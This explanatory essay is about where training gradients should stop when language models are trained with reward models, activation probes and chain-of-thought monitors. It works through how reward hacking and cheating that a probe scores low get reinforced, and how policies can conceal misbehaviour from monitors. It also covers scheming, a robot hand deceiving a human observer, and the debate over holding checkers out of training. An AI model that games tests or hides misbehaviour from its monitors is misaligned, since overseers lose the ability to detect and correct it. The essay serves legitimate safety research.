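# Where gradients should stop when AI models are trained with learned overseers

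## How a checker's verdict reaches the model being trained

Developers make a large language model by training a neural network to predict text and then adjusting it, in a stage called post-training, so that it answers questions, writes code and declines some requests. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces an output, the output receives a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. In mathematics and programming, a short program can often compute the reward by comparing an answer with a key or running tests. No such program exists for most other things people want from a model, such as accuracy in a long answer or the absence of deception, and human graders cannot keep up with the number of outputs an RL run produces. Developers therefore train a second system to grade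 the outputs.

The policy is the model being trained, and a checker is any learned system that judges it. Because checkers make mistakes, a better score may reflect either better behavior or obfuscation, in which the policy still misbehaves but the checker no longer detects it. Which of these happens depends partly on how training uses the checker's verdict to update the policy's weights.

### Three checkers for one coding agent

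Developers training a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, might give it a bug to fix and a suite of tests, then reward it according to the share of tests that pass. The agent can earn reward by fixing the bug or by writing code that returns the expected answers for those tests and is useless for anything else. Researchers call the second approach reward hacking. The blog post *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, on synthetic mathematics problems with a loophole planted in the program that computed the reward. The model learned to copy a value straight from the prompt.

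A reward model would grade the agent's finished code. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which developers collect comparisons between outputs and train a network, generally a language model, to predict what a human verifier would have decided. The paper notes that a large network can fit a limited set of comparisons in many ways, some of which give high scores to bad work. If RL optimizes such a score hard enough, the score can keep rising while quality falls, which is called reward-model overoptimization.

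A probe is a small classifier that uses the policy's internal activations to estimate, say, the probability that the agent is cheating. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer of the policy's network computes while the agent works, and they often encode abstract properties of whatever the network is processing. To build a probe, researchers record activations on examples labeled honest or cheating and fit the classifier to the labels. Prasad and colleagues treat the probe's output as a degree of belief and test whether it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the cases scored at 0.9 turn out positive.

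Probes need little extra computation, because the policy has to compute its activations anyway. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used them to detect jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its restrictions) and found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the policy's size, at almost no extra computation. In the planted-loophole experiment, the probe also detected the cheating almost perfectly, but it added very little because the cheating was easy to see in the output. Probes are more appealing when the output doesn't reveal the problem. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, also see probes as valuable training signals because they can reward a good internal process as well as a good output, but they worry about Goodhart's law, which says that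 a measure may stop being reliable once it becomes a target.

A reward model is usually a separate network that receives the policy's text, whereas a probe receives the policy's own activations. The two can still be similar in architecture. A comment on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a forum essay by a Google DeepMind researcher, rightly pointed out that a reward model with a linear output layer is basically a probe on the network's last layer. But for the mathematics of training, the difference matters more than the similarity.

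The coding agent also writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought (CoT), before it acts. A CoT monitor is a language model that reads this text and flags misbehavior, such as a plan to special-case the tests. It is now common to have a language model review an agent's actions, its CoT or both, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026). OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitoring only actions and final outputs did far worse than monitoring the CoT. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by a large group of researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, cautioned that CoT monitoring misses some misbehavior and may be fragile. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which an observer can tell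 from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it works as intended.

### Routes from the checker to the policy

The direct gradient is the most forceful route. Training software calculates how a small change in each weight would change a given number. If that number is the probe's score, the software can trace it back through the probe and the activations to the policy's weights, then adjust those weights to lower the score. The DeepMind researcher's essay describes this as giving the policy "strong gradient signals on how to break" the probe.

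Under reward-only pressure, the checker's score enters RL as a plain number, just as the share of passing tests does, and no gradient passes through the checker. Prasad and colleagues built such a system to reduce hallucinations (confident false claims). One pair of probes finds a doubtful claim in the policy's answer. The policy then chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and another probe scores how well it did so. The reward is that score multiplied by ratings for legibility and for staying on topic. The probes read the activations of a copy of the original model that stays frozen while the policy trains.

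A checker can also be used earlier, to filter the training data. Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* studied a training run in which the open model OLMo 2 7B began complying with some harmful requests it had previously refused. The researchers used a probe to find the training examples responsible, removed them and trained again, and the harmful behavior fell by 63%. The probe's score was not used in a loss or a reward. But filtering can come close to reward-only pressure when the examples are the policy's own outputs. If developers discard the outputs that a checker flags and fine-tune on the rest, the first update is the same as one step of RL with a reward of 1 for each output kept and 0 for each one discarded.

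A verdict reaches the model most slowly through people's decisions. Suppose a team trains four versions of the coding agent, runs a CoT monitor over a sample of each version's work, and releases the one with the fewest flags. The monitor's output helped decide which model users get, even though no training update used it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* asks developers to make choices of this general kind by weighing how their development decisions affect the ability to monitor. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, agrees that this deserves weight but treats it as one consideration among many, which others may override. The pressure from such a choice is small, since picking the best of four runs conveys at most two bits of information about the monitor, while an RL run may use many thousands of scores.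 The pressure accumulates if the team changes its training recipe and tries again each time the monitor raises too many flags.

Information can also flow from the policy to the checker. A co-trained checker is one that developers update during the policy's training, usually on the policy's new outputs; the essay on model internals gives the example of retraining a probe every 100 steps. These updates change the checker's weights and need not change the policy's, but they do change how the policy is scored, so an output that scored low before an update may score high afterward. Engineers also need to block the gradient from a co-trained probe's own training loss. That loss depends on the policy's activations, so without a block, fitting the probe will also adjust the policy in the direction that makes the probe more accurate. This gradient is separate from any that reaches the policy through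 the probe's score, but papers and forum threads often discuss "the gradient" between a policy and a probe as if there were only one.

### The two terms of the gradient

Let y be a response from the coding agent, r(y) its reward from the tests, h(y) the policy's activations on that response, and s the probe's score, which is near 1 when the activations look like cheating. A number λ sets the price of a high score. The developers want to maximize the average net reward,

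J = E[ r(y) − λ·s(h(y)) ]

where E stands for the average over the responses that the policy samples. The policy's weights affect J in two places. They determine how probable each response is, and they determine which activations go with it. The product rule of calculus therefore yields two terms:

∇J = E[ (r(y) − λ·s(h(y))) · ∇log π(y) ] + E[ −λ·∇s(h(y)) ]

Here π(y) is the probability the policy gives to y, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the policy's weights. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) derives the general form of this equation for any case where the same parameters appear in both a probability distribution and the quantity averaged over it.

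The term with ∇log π(y) is the reward-only term. It multiplies the change in weights that would make a response more likely by that response's net reward. The score enters only as a number, so the formula holds even if whatever produced it is discontinuous or a black box. This is why RL can use a test suite, a human grader or a CoT monitor in the same way. Schulman and colleagues note that such estimates tend to have higher variance than those that differentiate the score itself, and that the variance often grows in proportion to the number of sampled variables.

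The term with ∇s(h(y)) is the direct gradient. It holds the response fixed and changes the activations so that the same words receive a lower score. This is possible because a network's activations can change without changing its words. A commenter under the forum post *No, detached linear probes won't save us* points out that one can rotate the directions in which a network encodes its concepts, make compensating changes elsewhere in the weights, and leave the probability of every text unchanged. The direct gradient can push the weights along such a rotation, but the reward-only term cannot.

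In ordinary RL, no direct gradient flows to the policy from a reward model or CoT monitor that receives only text. The policy samples its words, and in the analysis by Schulman and colleagues, a sampled variable blocks the derivative's path. A direct gradient can reach the policy from a probe on its own activations, because every step from the policy's weights to the probe's score is differentiable.

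One option is to detach the probe by wrapping its score in a stop-gradient, which *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) describes as a function that returns its input unchanged but has a gradient of zero everywhere. The software then treats the score as a constant and drops the direct-gradient term. The update no longer follows the full derivative of J, because it ignores the score's dependence on the weights. That dependence remains, so the same response may score 0.9 today and 0.6 after a thousand updates if the policy's internal encoding has shifted for some other reason.

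The other way is to score y on a frozen copy of the model, as Prasad and colleagues did. The score then depends only on the text, so the direct-gradient term is zero and a given response keeps the same score throughout training. This requires an extra pass through a second model for every response. Researchers disagree about whether removing the term prevents concealment in practice. *No, detached linear probes won't save us* argues that RL can reach the same result more slowly, and its critics reply that the typical failures are different.

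### Three responses and a price on cheating

To see what the reward-only term can do by itself, suppose λ is 1 and the coding agent gives one of three responses to a hard task, each with probability one third. One is an honest fix that passes 60% of the tests. The other two cheat in different ways and pass all the tests, but the probe gives one a high score and the other a low score.

| Response | Reward r | Probe score s | Net reward r − s | Compared with the mean |
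|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.03 |
| Openly cheating | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.37 |
| Cheating that scores low | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.33 |

The mean net reward is about 0.47. RL algorithms commonly subtract such an average from each reward, and Schulman and colleagues show that this leaves the expected update unchanged and usually reduces its noise a great deal. Training then makes responses with rewards above the mean more likely and those below it less likely. The reward for cheating with a low probe score is ten times as far above the mean as the reward for honest work, so training favors that cheating even though no gradient has passed through the probe.

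In one fairly large update, the log-odds of the policy's responses shift by the differences in the last column. Open cheating falls from 33% to 22% of responses, honest work stays at 33%, and low-scoring cheating rises to 45%. The mean net reward is now about 0.55, which is higher than the net reward for honest work, so further training makes honest work less likely too. The average probe score drops from 0.40 to 0.32 over the same update, which looks like progress, but the agent still cheats in about two thirds of its responses, exactly as often as before.

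The outcome depends on the penalty weight λ and on what the policy samples. Honest work gets more reward than open cheating when λ exceeds 0.5, but it gets more than low-scoring cheating only when λ exceeds 4. Between those values, the penalty removes the cheating that the probe detects, and low-scoring cheating gets the most reward. If the policy never samples low-scoring cheating, RL cannot reinforce it, and honest work wins at λ = 1.

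A direct gradient could also lower the openly cheating response's score from 0.9 toward 0.2 without changing its code, and that response would then receive a reward of 0.8 too. With a frozen copy, open cheating keeps scoring 0.9 however long training lasts.

Developers often also add a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving its output distribution away from that of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before RL. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of log π(y) − log π₀(y) over the policy's outputs, where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to response y. If β is the weight on this penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y)·exp(net reward/β). Suppose the reference model produces low-scoring cheating 1% of the time and splits the remainder evenly between honest work and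 open cheating. At β = 1, the best policy is honest in 59% of responses and cheats openly in 39%. At β = 0.1, it is honest in 70%, open cheating has almost vanished, and low-scoring cheating has grown to 28%. At β = 0.05, low-scoring cheating makes up 89% of responses. A strong enough KL penalty can keep a rare way of cheating rare, but a very strong one also preserves the reference model's faults.

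The penalty applies only to outputs, so it does not penalize changes in activations that leave the outputs unchanged. Researchers also use the same divergence to measure what training changed. Prasad and colleagues compared their trained policy with the base model word by word and found the divergence 10–20% larger on unsupported claims than on supported ones, though results varied widely between runs. This gives some support to their view that training mostly changed what they intended it to change.

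According to the DeepMind researcher's essay, developers commonly train freely on a model's behavior, avoid training on its chain of thought, and leave its internals alone mostly because nobody has gone to the trouble of training on them. The researcher finds no fundamental reason for drawing the lines there and says the answer depends on facts that nobody has yet established. A developer with a reward model, a probe and a CoT monitor still has to decide which routes into the policy to open for each checker, and which checkers should have none so that they can serve as held-out checks on the finished model.

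## The case for keeping some checkers out of training entirely

A probe or a CoT monitor can help developers decide whether to release a model, and it can also supply a training signal. Some researchers hold that these uses conflict, because a policy trained to satisfy a checker will tend to pass whether or not it behaves well. They would use some checkers only for inspection and accept the loss of a training signal.

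### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He wrote that training against a detector of "unaligned thoughts" selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He concluded that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". Interpretability is the study of what a network's internal computations represent.

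The coding agent's three responses show how this can happen. Cheating that the probe scored low earned the full reward for passing tests, while honest work earned only part of it, so training favored the cheating.

Yudkowsky wrote "partially" for both effects and didn't estimate the size of either, so his argument is compatible with training against a checker improving a model a good deal. But the misbehavior that survives will be the kind the checker misses, so passing the same check later is much weaker evidence that the model behaves well. Elsewhere in the list, he wrote that nobody has a general way to put a chosen inner property into a network or to verify that it is there. If he is right, checkers that can read such properties are scarce, and training against one would make it less useful for later checks.

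The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls this argument "100% right" about language models in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), but he allows two exceptions. One is interpretability thorough enough to detect any bad thought, which he considers unlikely. The other is a design modeled on the human brain. People feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system reads beliefs and trains on them. In his account, this reward changes what a person wants, while errors in prediction change what the person believes, so the reward doesn't directly push beliefs into a form that the reward system can't read. Language models have no such separation. Byrnes later added a footnote conceding that even in his scheme, the reward will reinforce an undetected deceptive plan if one arises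 by chance. The reward-only term likewise reinforces low-scoring cheating.

### The "most forbidden technique"

In March 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz turned Yudkowsky's argument into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a post in his AI newsletter. In his description, a model produces an output X by some method M, and people inspect M with a technique T. He wrote that developers should train only on X, never on M or T, because T is how they find out that the model is misbehaving. He was responding to *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI. The paper reported that a model under strong pressure on its CoT could keep cheating without revealing it there.

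Mowshowitz's rule covers gradients and any other use of a CoT monitor's findings that ends up affecting a language model, whether the monitored one or another. He quotes a parody by the researcher known as Davidad, in which Frog puts the chain of thought in a stop-gradient box and Toad replies that there is still selection pressure. Baker and colleagues described a possible case in their own work. When engineers patch the loopholes that a monitor exposes in a training environment, the ones it missed remain, and training may steer the model toward those. They had not yet found evidence of this effect.

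Read literally, this version would bar developers from changing any model in response to a monitor's warning, which would leave the monitor with little use. Mowshowitz seems to recognize this, because he also calls the pressure from T precious and tells developers to use it wisely, so his rule is closer to a limit on that pressure than a ban. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, similarly recommends putting as little selection pressure on the chain of thought as possible in the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* In the training he described, RL rewarded only the model's actions, although an earlier stage had fine-tuned the model on examples that included reasoning.

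*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* proposes another variant, in which developers could train against interpretability tools only at the end, with no capability training during or after that stage. They would run their evaluations on the version saved beforehand, trust the new version no more than that one, and make both equally available. Because the evaluations would use the earlier version, training against the tools could not distort the results. Developers would also be much less tempted to train a failing model until it passed, since doing so would not qualify it for release.

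### Kokotajlo's narrower rule and Wentworth's wider one

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, doesn't think any strong principle allows training on behavior but forbids training on the chain of thought. In a comment on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), he points out that good behavior in training is only a proxy for good behavior in the high-stakes situations people care about. His condition is that developers keep some test of what the model is really thinking and never train on it or on "anything remotely similar to it". He considers the chain of thought the best candidate but would prefer to have several tests.

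Under this rule, a team that relies on a CoT monitor for its final inspection could train against a probe for an unrelated fault, but a team that relies on probes could not train against one probe and treat a nearly identical one as held out. There is no agreed measure of how similar two checkers are, and checkers with different designs may still make the same mistakes. Developers can also break the rule unintentionally. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that there are many ways to accidentally put pressure on properties that developers meant to hold out, and that evaluations can then badly mislead them.

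John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, extends the worry to the outputs that Mowshowitz's rule still allows training on. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he observes that engineers usually make things safe by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Anything that hides faults breaks this loop. His example is a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some bugs, but they also stop reporting errors, so the program fails silently.

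Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human judgments of a model's outputs supply the reward, has the same structure. RLHF trains away the faults that people notice and leaves those they systematically overlook, which is why he calls it "uniquely terrible" among alignment schemes. This can happen even when the model isn't clever. He cites a simulated robot hand that learned to place itself in front of a ball so that a human observer would think it had grasped the ball.

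A commenter on the essay objected that Wentworth had divided cases into those where iteration works and those where it fails, when RLHF might fix enough faults to turn a failing project into a successful one. Wentworth replied that companies will train away visible faults anyway, so safety researchers add nothing by working on RLHF. That reply concerns how researchers should spend their time and does not rebut the commenter's point about RLHF's effect on a given model. Wentworth would prefer to understand a network well enough to write the intended goal into it directly, which nobody can yet do.

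### Discarding a failed model versus training it until it passes

Matt MacDermott argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) that validating with a checker degrades it more slowly than training against it does. Validation here means testing a model at the end of training and deciding whether to keep it. If validation degraded a checker just as fast, there would be little point in keeping one out of training.

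MacDermott imagines a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues what its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The test is also easy to circumvent, because every misaligned model that fails it has weights very close to those of a misaligned model that passes. If developers add a penalty for failing the test, training will probably move a failing model to the nearby one that passes, leaving the chance of ending up with an aligned model at about 10%.

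Suppose they instead save the test for the end, discard any model that fails, and start again with another idea from the list. Aligned models that pass and misaligned models that pass then each make up 9% of all runs, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. MacDermott says the 10% is a guess about how training would behave, while the 50% follows from the setup. He compares the two methods to two ways of finding a French speaker to give a million pounds to. Someone who asks strangers to translate a sentence will probably find one. Someone who puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize will get the first person who walks past, who will have used ChatGPT to translate it.

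The same comparison works with more optimistic invented numbers. Of 100 training runs, 20 produce a misaligned model. A checker flags 18 of these and 4 of the 80 aligned models. If the developers discard all 22 flagged models, 2 of the remaining 78 are misaligned, or 2.6%.

Now suppose the developers keep training the flagged models until they all pass, and that half of the 18 misaligned ones become aligned while the other half learn to hide their misalignment. Together with the 2 that the checker missed at the start, that leaves 11 misaligned models in 100, down from 20. But all 100 models now pass, so the checker can't help find the 11.

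*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, uses a form of Bayes' rule that separates the two effects:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models)

Without training against the checker, the odds that a model is aligned start at 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. Aligned models pass 95% of the time and misaligned ones 10%, so a pass multiplies the odds by 9.5, to 38 to 1. Training against the checker raises the starting odds to 89 to 11, or about 8 to 1, but every model then passes, so a pass no longer changes the odds. To match the 38 to 1 reached by discarding models that fail, training would have to align about 97% of the 18 misaligned models the checker catches, which in practice means all 18.

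The reply's general point is that either method can be better. Training on a proxy early, while a model's values are still easy to change, might raise the starting odds of alignment by more than it weakens the test. It might also be worse than having no test. If developers reward a model for confessing few mistakes, a mostly aligned model that made some may be less likely to pass the test than a dishonest model that never admits any.

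We can illustrate Kokotajlo's rule with the same numbers by adding a second checker with the same error rates and assuming, generously, that its mistakes are unrelated to the original checker's.

| What the developers do | Models left | Misaligned | Share misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every run | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Train flagged models until they pass | 100 | 11 | 11% |
| Discard flagged models | 78 | 2 | 2.6% |
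| Train against one checker, then discard what the other flags | about 86 | about 1.1 | 1.3% |
| Discard whatever either checker flags | about 72 | about 0.2 | 0.3% |

Training against one checker and holding out the other does better than having a single checker and never training on it, and it leaves more usable models. Holding out both gives the lowest share of misaligned models but discards more than a quarter of the runs. These results support keeping at least one good checker out of training. Whether to keep all of them out depends on how much is lost by discarding a run.

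These calculations assume that runs are independent, which a commenter on MacDermott's post doubted. Many ideas may work if alignment is easy, and perhaps none will if it is hard. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea on MacDermott's list works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt is still 50% likely to be aligned, but one that passes after one failure is only 10% likely to be, and one that passes after two failures about 1%. A team that keeps going until something passes will end up with an aligned model 10% of the time, the same as without the test. MacDermott agreed that discarding models that fail helps only when some ideas work and others don't.

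Real validation also differs from drawing models at random, because developers use the scores of earlier models to decide what to try next. Mowshowitz worries about this indirect pressure. MacDermott concedes that people can overfit to a validation test this way, but says that in ordinary machine learning this is a much smaller problem than overfitting to training data. A pass is therefore stronger evidence when the team reports how many models it discarded and what it changed between attempts.

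### Is the ban on training against internals an isolated demand for rigor?

In February 2026, the forum post *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* used Mowshowitz's rule to criticize Goodfire, an interpretability company that had written about using its methods in training. Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher who wrote *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, thought such criticism went too far. He warned of an "isolated demand for rigor", meaning a standard of proof applied to one method but not to others. He argued that all model training optimizes some proxy for desired behavior, and that checkers of outputs are imperfect too, so anyone who accepts training on outputs but wants to forbid training on internals needs evidence that internals are different. Nanda also thinks internals might show something that outputs can't easily show, which is whether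 a model behaved well for the right reasons or only because it knew someone was watching.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* notes that the charge doesn't fit Wentworth, because he objects to optimizing proxies of every kind. The charge has more force against the narrower rules, and the researcher Bronson Schoen answered it in a comment on Nanda's essay. He argued that the important thing is to have a held-out detector. Developers who train on behavior can still check the chain of thought that led to it and the activations that produced both. If they train on the activations and the bad signs disappear, they have nothing further upstream to check, and the obvious possibility is that the activations now conceal the problem.

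Nanda replied that "model internals" covers many things. Training might break a linear probe and leave a nonlinear one working, or break probes for one concept and leave those for others intact. If so, developers could train on some internals and still use others as a held-out check. Schoen's argument gives a good reason never to train on every internal checker at once, but it doesn't show that training on one ruins the others, which experiments would need to test.

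They also disagree about who has to run those experiments before a method is used. Schoen expects companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it causes obfuscation, and he considers this burden of proof backward. Nanda thinks outsiders could easily test for obfuscation, but that critics should also show that the tool the method damages was worth protecting. In February 2026, he wrote that he trusted no existing lie detector and that Anthropic's use of interpretability in its published reports on new models was still experimental. He thought the case for protecting the chain of thought had been easier to win because anyone can read it and it is clearly useful. By the same reasoning, the case for keeping probes out of training will get stronger as probes improve.

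### Known faults that stay in the model

The rule's drawback is that developers who see a fault cannot use the most direct means of removing it. Yudkowsky described a related difficulty in MIRI's list: learning that a moderately capable system is planning to kill people does not enable anyone to build a highly capable system that isn't.

MacDermott argued that a developer who detects misalignment can start over with a different idea, instead of having to stop developing AI or train against the detector. Starting over can be expensive. In the example with 100 runs, 78% pass, so a team needs about 1.3 runs on average to get a model it can keep. With MacDermott's own numbers, only 18% pass, and the average rises to 5.6 runs. In the reply to his post, hypothetical runs cost $10 billion each and the company will tolerate losing several of them. At that price, 5.6 runs would cost $56 billion.

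A company that can afford only one training run, and will release the model whatever the checker finds, gains little from keeping the checker out of training. Its model has a 20% chance of being misaligned without training against the checker and an 11% chance with it. The company could still use a held-out checker to decide when to restrict the model or monitor it closely, but if it won't do those things either, training against the checker is the better choice. Most of the strict position's advantage depends on developers being willing to reject a model that fails.

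Developers have options between penalizing the model and starting training over. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* lists several, such as repairing the environment that made cheating possible, dropping the flagged examples, or having a language model describe the fault and then training on a general principle that would exclude it. The essay argues, largely from intuition, that many of these should teach less concealment than penalizing each detected instance. Mowshowitz would count all of them as pressure, since each begins with the checker's verdict.

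The essay is also less strict than Kokotajlo about held-out tests. It says that keeping some back may be very important, but that developers could perhaps train against all their checkers if the set were diverse enough. A commenter objected that developers need a held-out measurement to know whether they got good behavior or obfuscation, and that anyone who gives it up should admit to being in an emergency. The essay's author agreed that held-out tests would be good to have, but replied that parents don't often avoid teaching a child how to behave in some situations just to have a fair test later. The author added that developers might accept a final test more closely related to the training signals if this let them train out much more bad behavior.

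How serious the rule's drawbacks are also depends on the fault. The essay favors training out sloppy work and reward hacking, but says developers should probably not deploy a model they catch scheming, that is, secretly working against them. Sloppy work is common and annoys customers every day, so leaving it in place is a serious drawback, and people can often find it by examining the output. Scheming may leave no trace in the output, which makes a checker kept out of training far more valuable. But both kinds of fault can appear in the same chain of thought. The commenter worried that companies would train on it to fix ordinary product faults and lose the evidence they would need in a case of real scheming. Mowshowitz sees strong incentives to do this, because the model looks better right away, users like to read the reasoning and want it to be presentable, and much of the long-term harm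 falls on other people.

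## The case for using internal probes as rewards without backpropagating through them

Goodfire's researchers and Neel Nanda accept that a policy can learn to satisfy a probe without behaving any better. *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), an essay by Goodfire's chief scientist Tom McGrath, concedes that naively backpropagating through a probe has this effect. But Nanda and the Goodfire researchers think the outcome depends on how developers use the probe in training, and that developers who never train on a model's internals give up information they can't get from its outputs.

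### What activations reveal that the output doesn't

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda argues that developers need models to behave well in strange situations where nobody can say exactly what good behavior would look like. Some properties may be much easier to specify by pointing to something inside the model than by writing a rule about its output.

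To check a model's claim about a minor court case for hallucination, a grader has to search for it, but the model may already have some internal sign that it was guessing. Prasad and colleagues found that probes on the activations of Gemma-3-12B, a mid-sized open model from Google, ranked its work better than the model did when asked. They had Gemma make 256 attempts to correct or retract each of its own flagged errors, then selected one attempt per error using either Gemma's written ratings or the probes. The selected attempts succeeded about 22% of the time with written ratings and about 34% with probes, compared with 17% for a single attempt.

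Prasad and colleagues suggest some reasons why a model might not use information it has. It may be uncertain whether the task calls for facts, since people also ask models for fiction. Earlier training may have rewarded confident answers because checking them was too expensive. Or the part of the network that detects a doubtful fact may have little influence on the part that writes the answer. In all these cases, a reward based on the model's activations could teach it to use that information.

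Some proponents also think a small probe is a safer reward than a large reward model, because it has far less capacity to fit its training labels in unintended ways and can only use concepts that the original model already represents. The probe can still learn to detect something that only correlates with the property its developers care about.

### "Not fighting gradient descent"

McGrath's essay gives the example of a model trained on mathematics solutions written in pirate slang. The model gets better at mathematics and also starts talking like a pirate. A developer who wants only the mathematics might find the direction in the network that represents pirate speech and delete that component from every update. Goodfire reports that this eventually fails. Predicting the training text well still requires learning the slang, so gradient descent finds another way to represent it.

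Goodfire's principle is to avoid interventions that push against what the model would learn from the training data. In Nanda's more exact version, an intervention has to be very robust if breaking it is the only way to do well on the task, but if the model can also do well by learning what the developers want, the intervention only has to be harder to get around than the desired behavior is to learn.

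In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. The model could fit the same training examples just as well by learning only to write insecure code, so an intervention that makes general malice a little harder to learn might be enough to prevent it. The pirate slang example is different because no narrower lesson would fit the training data as well.

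Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Nanda helped to develop, uses this idea. Researchers identify the directions in a model's activations that represent an unwanted concept and remove them during training, so the model has to fit the data some other way. This adds no penalty that the model could lower by hiding the concept. Nanda says the method "seems to somewhat work". Positive preventative steering does nearly the reverse. It adds a vector that induces an unwanted trait during training, which protects the model against acquiring the trait. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) compares this with inoculation prompting, which uses the prompt to induce the trait instead. The paper calls the success of both methods surprising and tries to explain it, using "evilness" as a test case.

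A detached probe applies the principle less completely, because it still gives the policy a score to raise. But the policy can raise that score only by changing what it writes, and Goodfire is betting that writing something better will often be the easiest change. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Goodfire's Dan Balsam and McGrath acknowledge that their techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet.

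### Training Gemma to correct its own claims

Prasad and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). They first had Gemma write several answers to each of about 21,000 questions on subjects such as law, medicine and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model with access to web search, extracted about 5 million factual claims from the answers and judged 23% of them unsupported. Gemma then tried to repair the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded most of the repairs. The researchers used these labels to train four probes on Gemma's activations.

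During RL, each step goes as follows:

1. The policy writes a long answer, and a localization probe marks the stretches of text that make a checkable claim.
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that each claim is a hallucination and flags those at 0.7 or above.
3. For each flagged claim, the policy writes 32 short continuations, which may maintain the claim, correct it or retract it.
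4. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads each continuation. One probe on its activations grades corrections and another grades retractions.
5. The RL algorithm compares the 32 rewards and makes the better continuations more likely.

The frozen copy also supplies the activations for the first two probes during training. The original Gemma serves as a language-model judge of qualities that the probes weren't trained to assess. An illegible or overlong continuation gets a reward of −0.2, and one that is too vague gets 0. Retractions are easier to learn than corrections, so the researchers capped the reward for retractions at 0.65, compared with 0.95 for corrections. They adjusted the retraction reward during training to aim for 60 corrections to every 40 retractions.

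After 360 steps, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model on 999 test questions. That reduction comes partly from the probes and the corrections they trigger while the model answers a user, with the system choosing the best of 32 continuations each time. The paper also reports how much each part contributes.

| System | Unsupported claims per answer | Change from the original |
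|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy alone | 15.8 | −10% |
| Trained policy, with its corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | −45% |
| The same, after counting errors repaired and true claims damaged | 7.4 | −58% |

Only the first 10 points come from the policy making fewer false claims without help. The next 35 come after a correction appears in the text, because the model doesn't build on the error and may also become more careful. Without further training, the original Gemma already reduces hallucinations by about 31% when given the same probes and the same opportunity to correct itself. Training raises that to about 57%, even without choosing among 32 continuations. Training therefore matters a good deal, but the headline figure describes a monitored system, not a model that has mostly stopped hallucinating.

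Rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818 in computing. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the judge would have cost $344,064 in search fees alone, about 90 times as much. The estimate doesn't account for the possibility that a more accurate judge might have needed fewer steps. The cheap alternative was to have Gemma judge the continuations in writing, but the policy hallucinated more when the team tried this in an earlier version of the project.

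### Did the policy learn to please the probes?

Gemini graded the trained policy's continuations independently of the probes. By its grades, the share of correctly flagged errors that the policy fixed or properly retracted on a single attempt rose from 17% to 52%. The policy made as many claims per answer as before, and its scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. If it had learned only to write text that scored well on the probes, Gemini's grades should not have risen this much. However, the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, so a mistake that Gemini makes consistently would affect both the reward and the evaluation. The team checked more than 500 examples by hand to look for such mistakes.

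The probes also kept working on the trained policy's own activations. The monitoring probes caught 61% of its hallucinations, almost the same as the 62% they caught in the original model. The reward probes were under more pressure because training used their scores directly, but representation drift had not made them useless. When the team used them to choose among the trained policy's continuations, about 55% of the chosen ones succeeded, whether the probes read the policy's activations or those of the frozen copy. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the intended behavior was easier here than evading the probes, but say that more optimization might change this.

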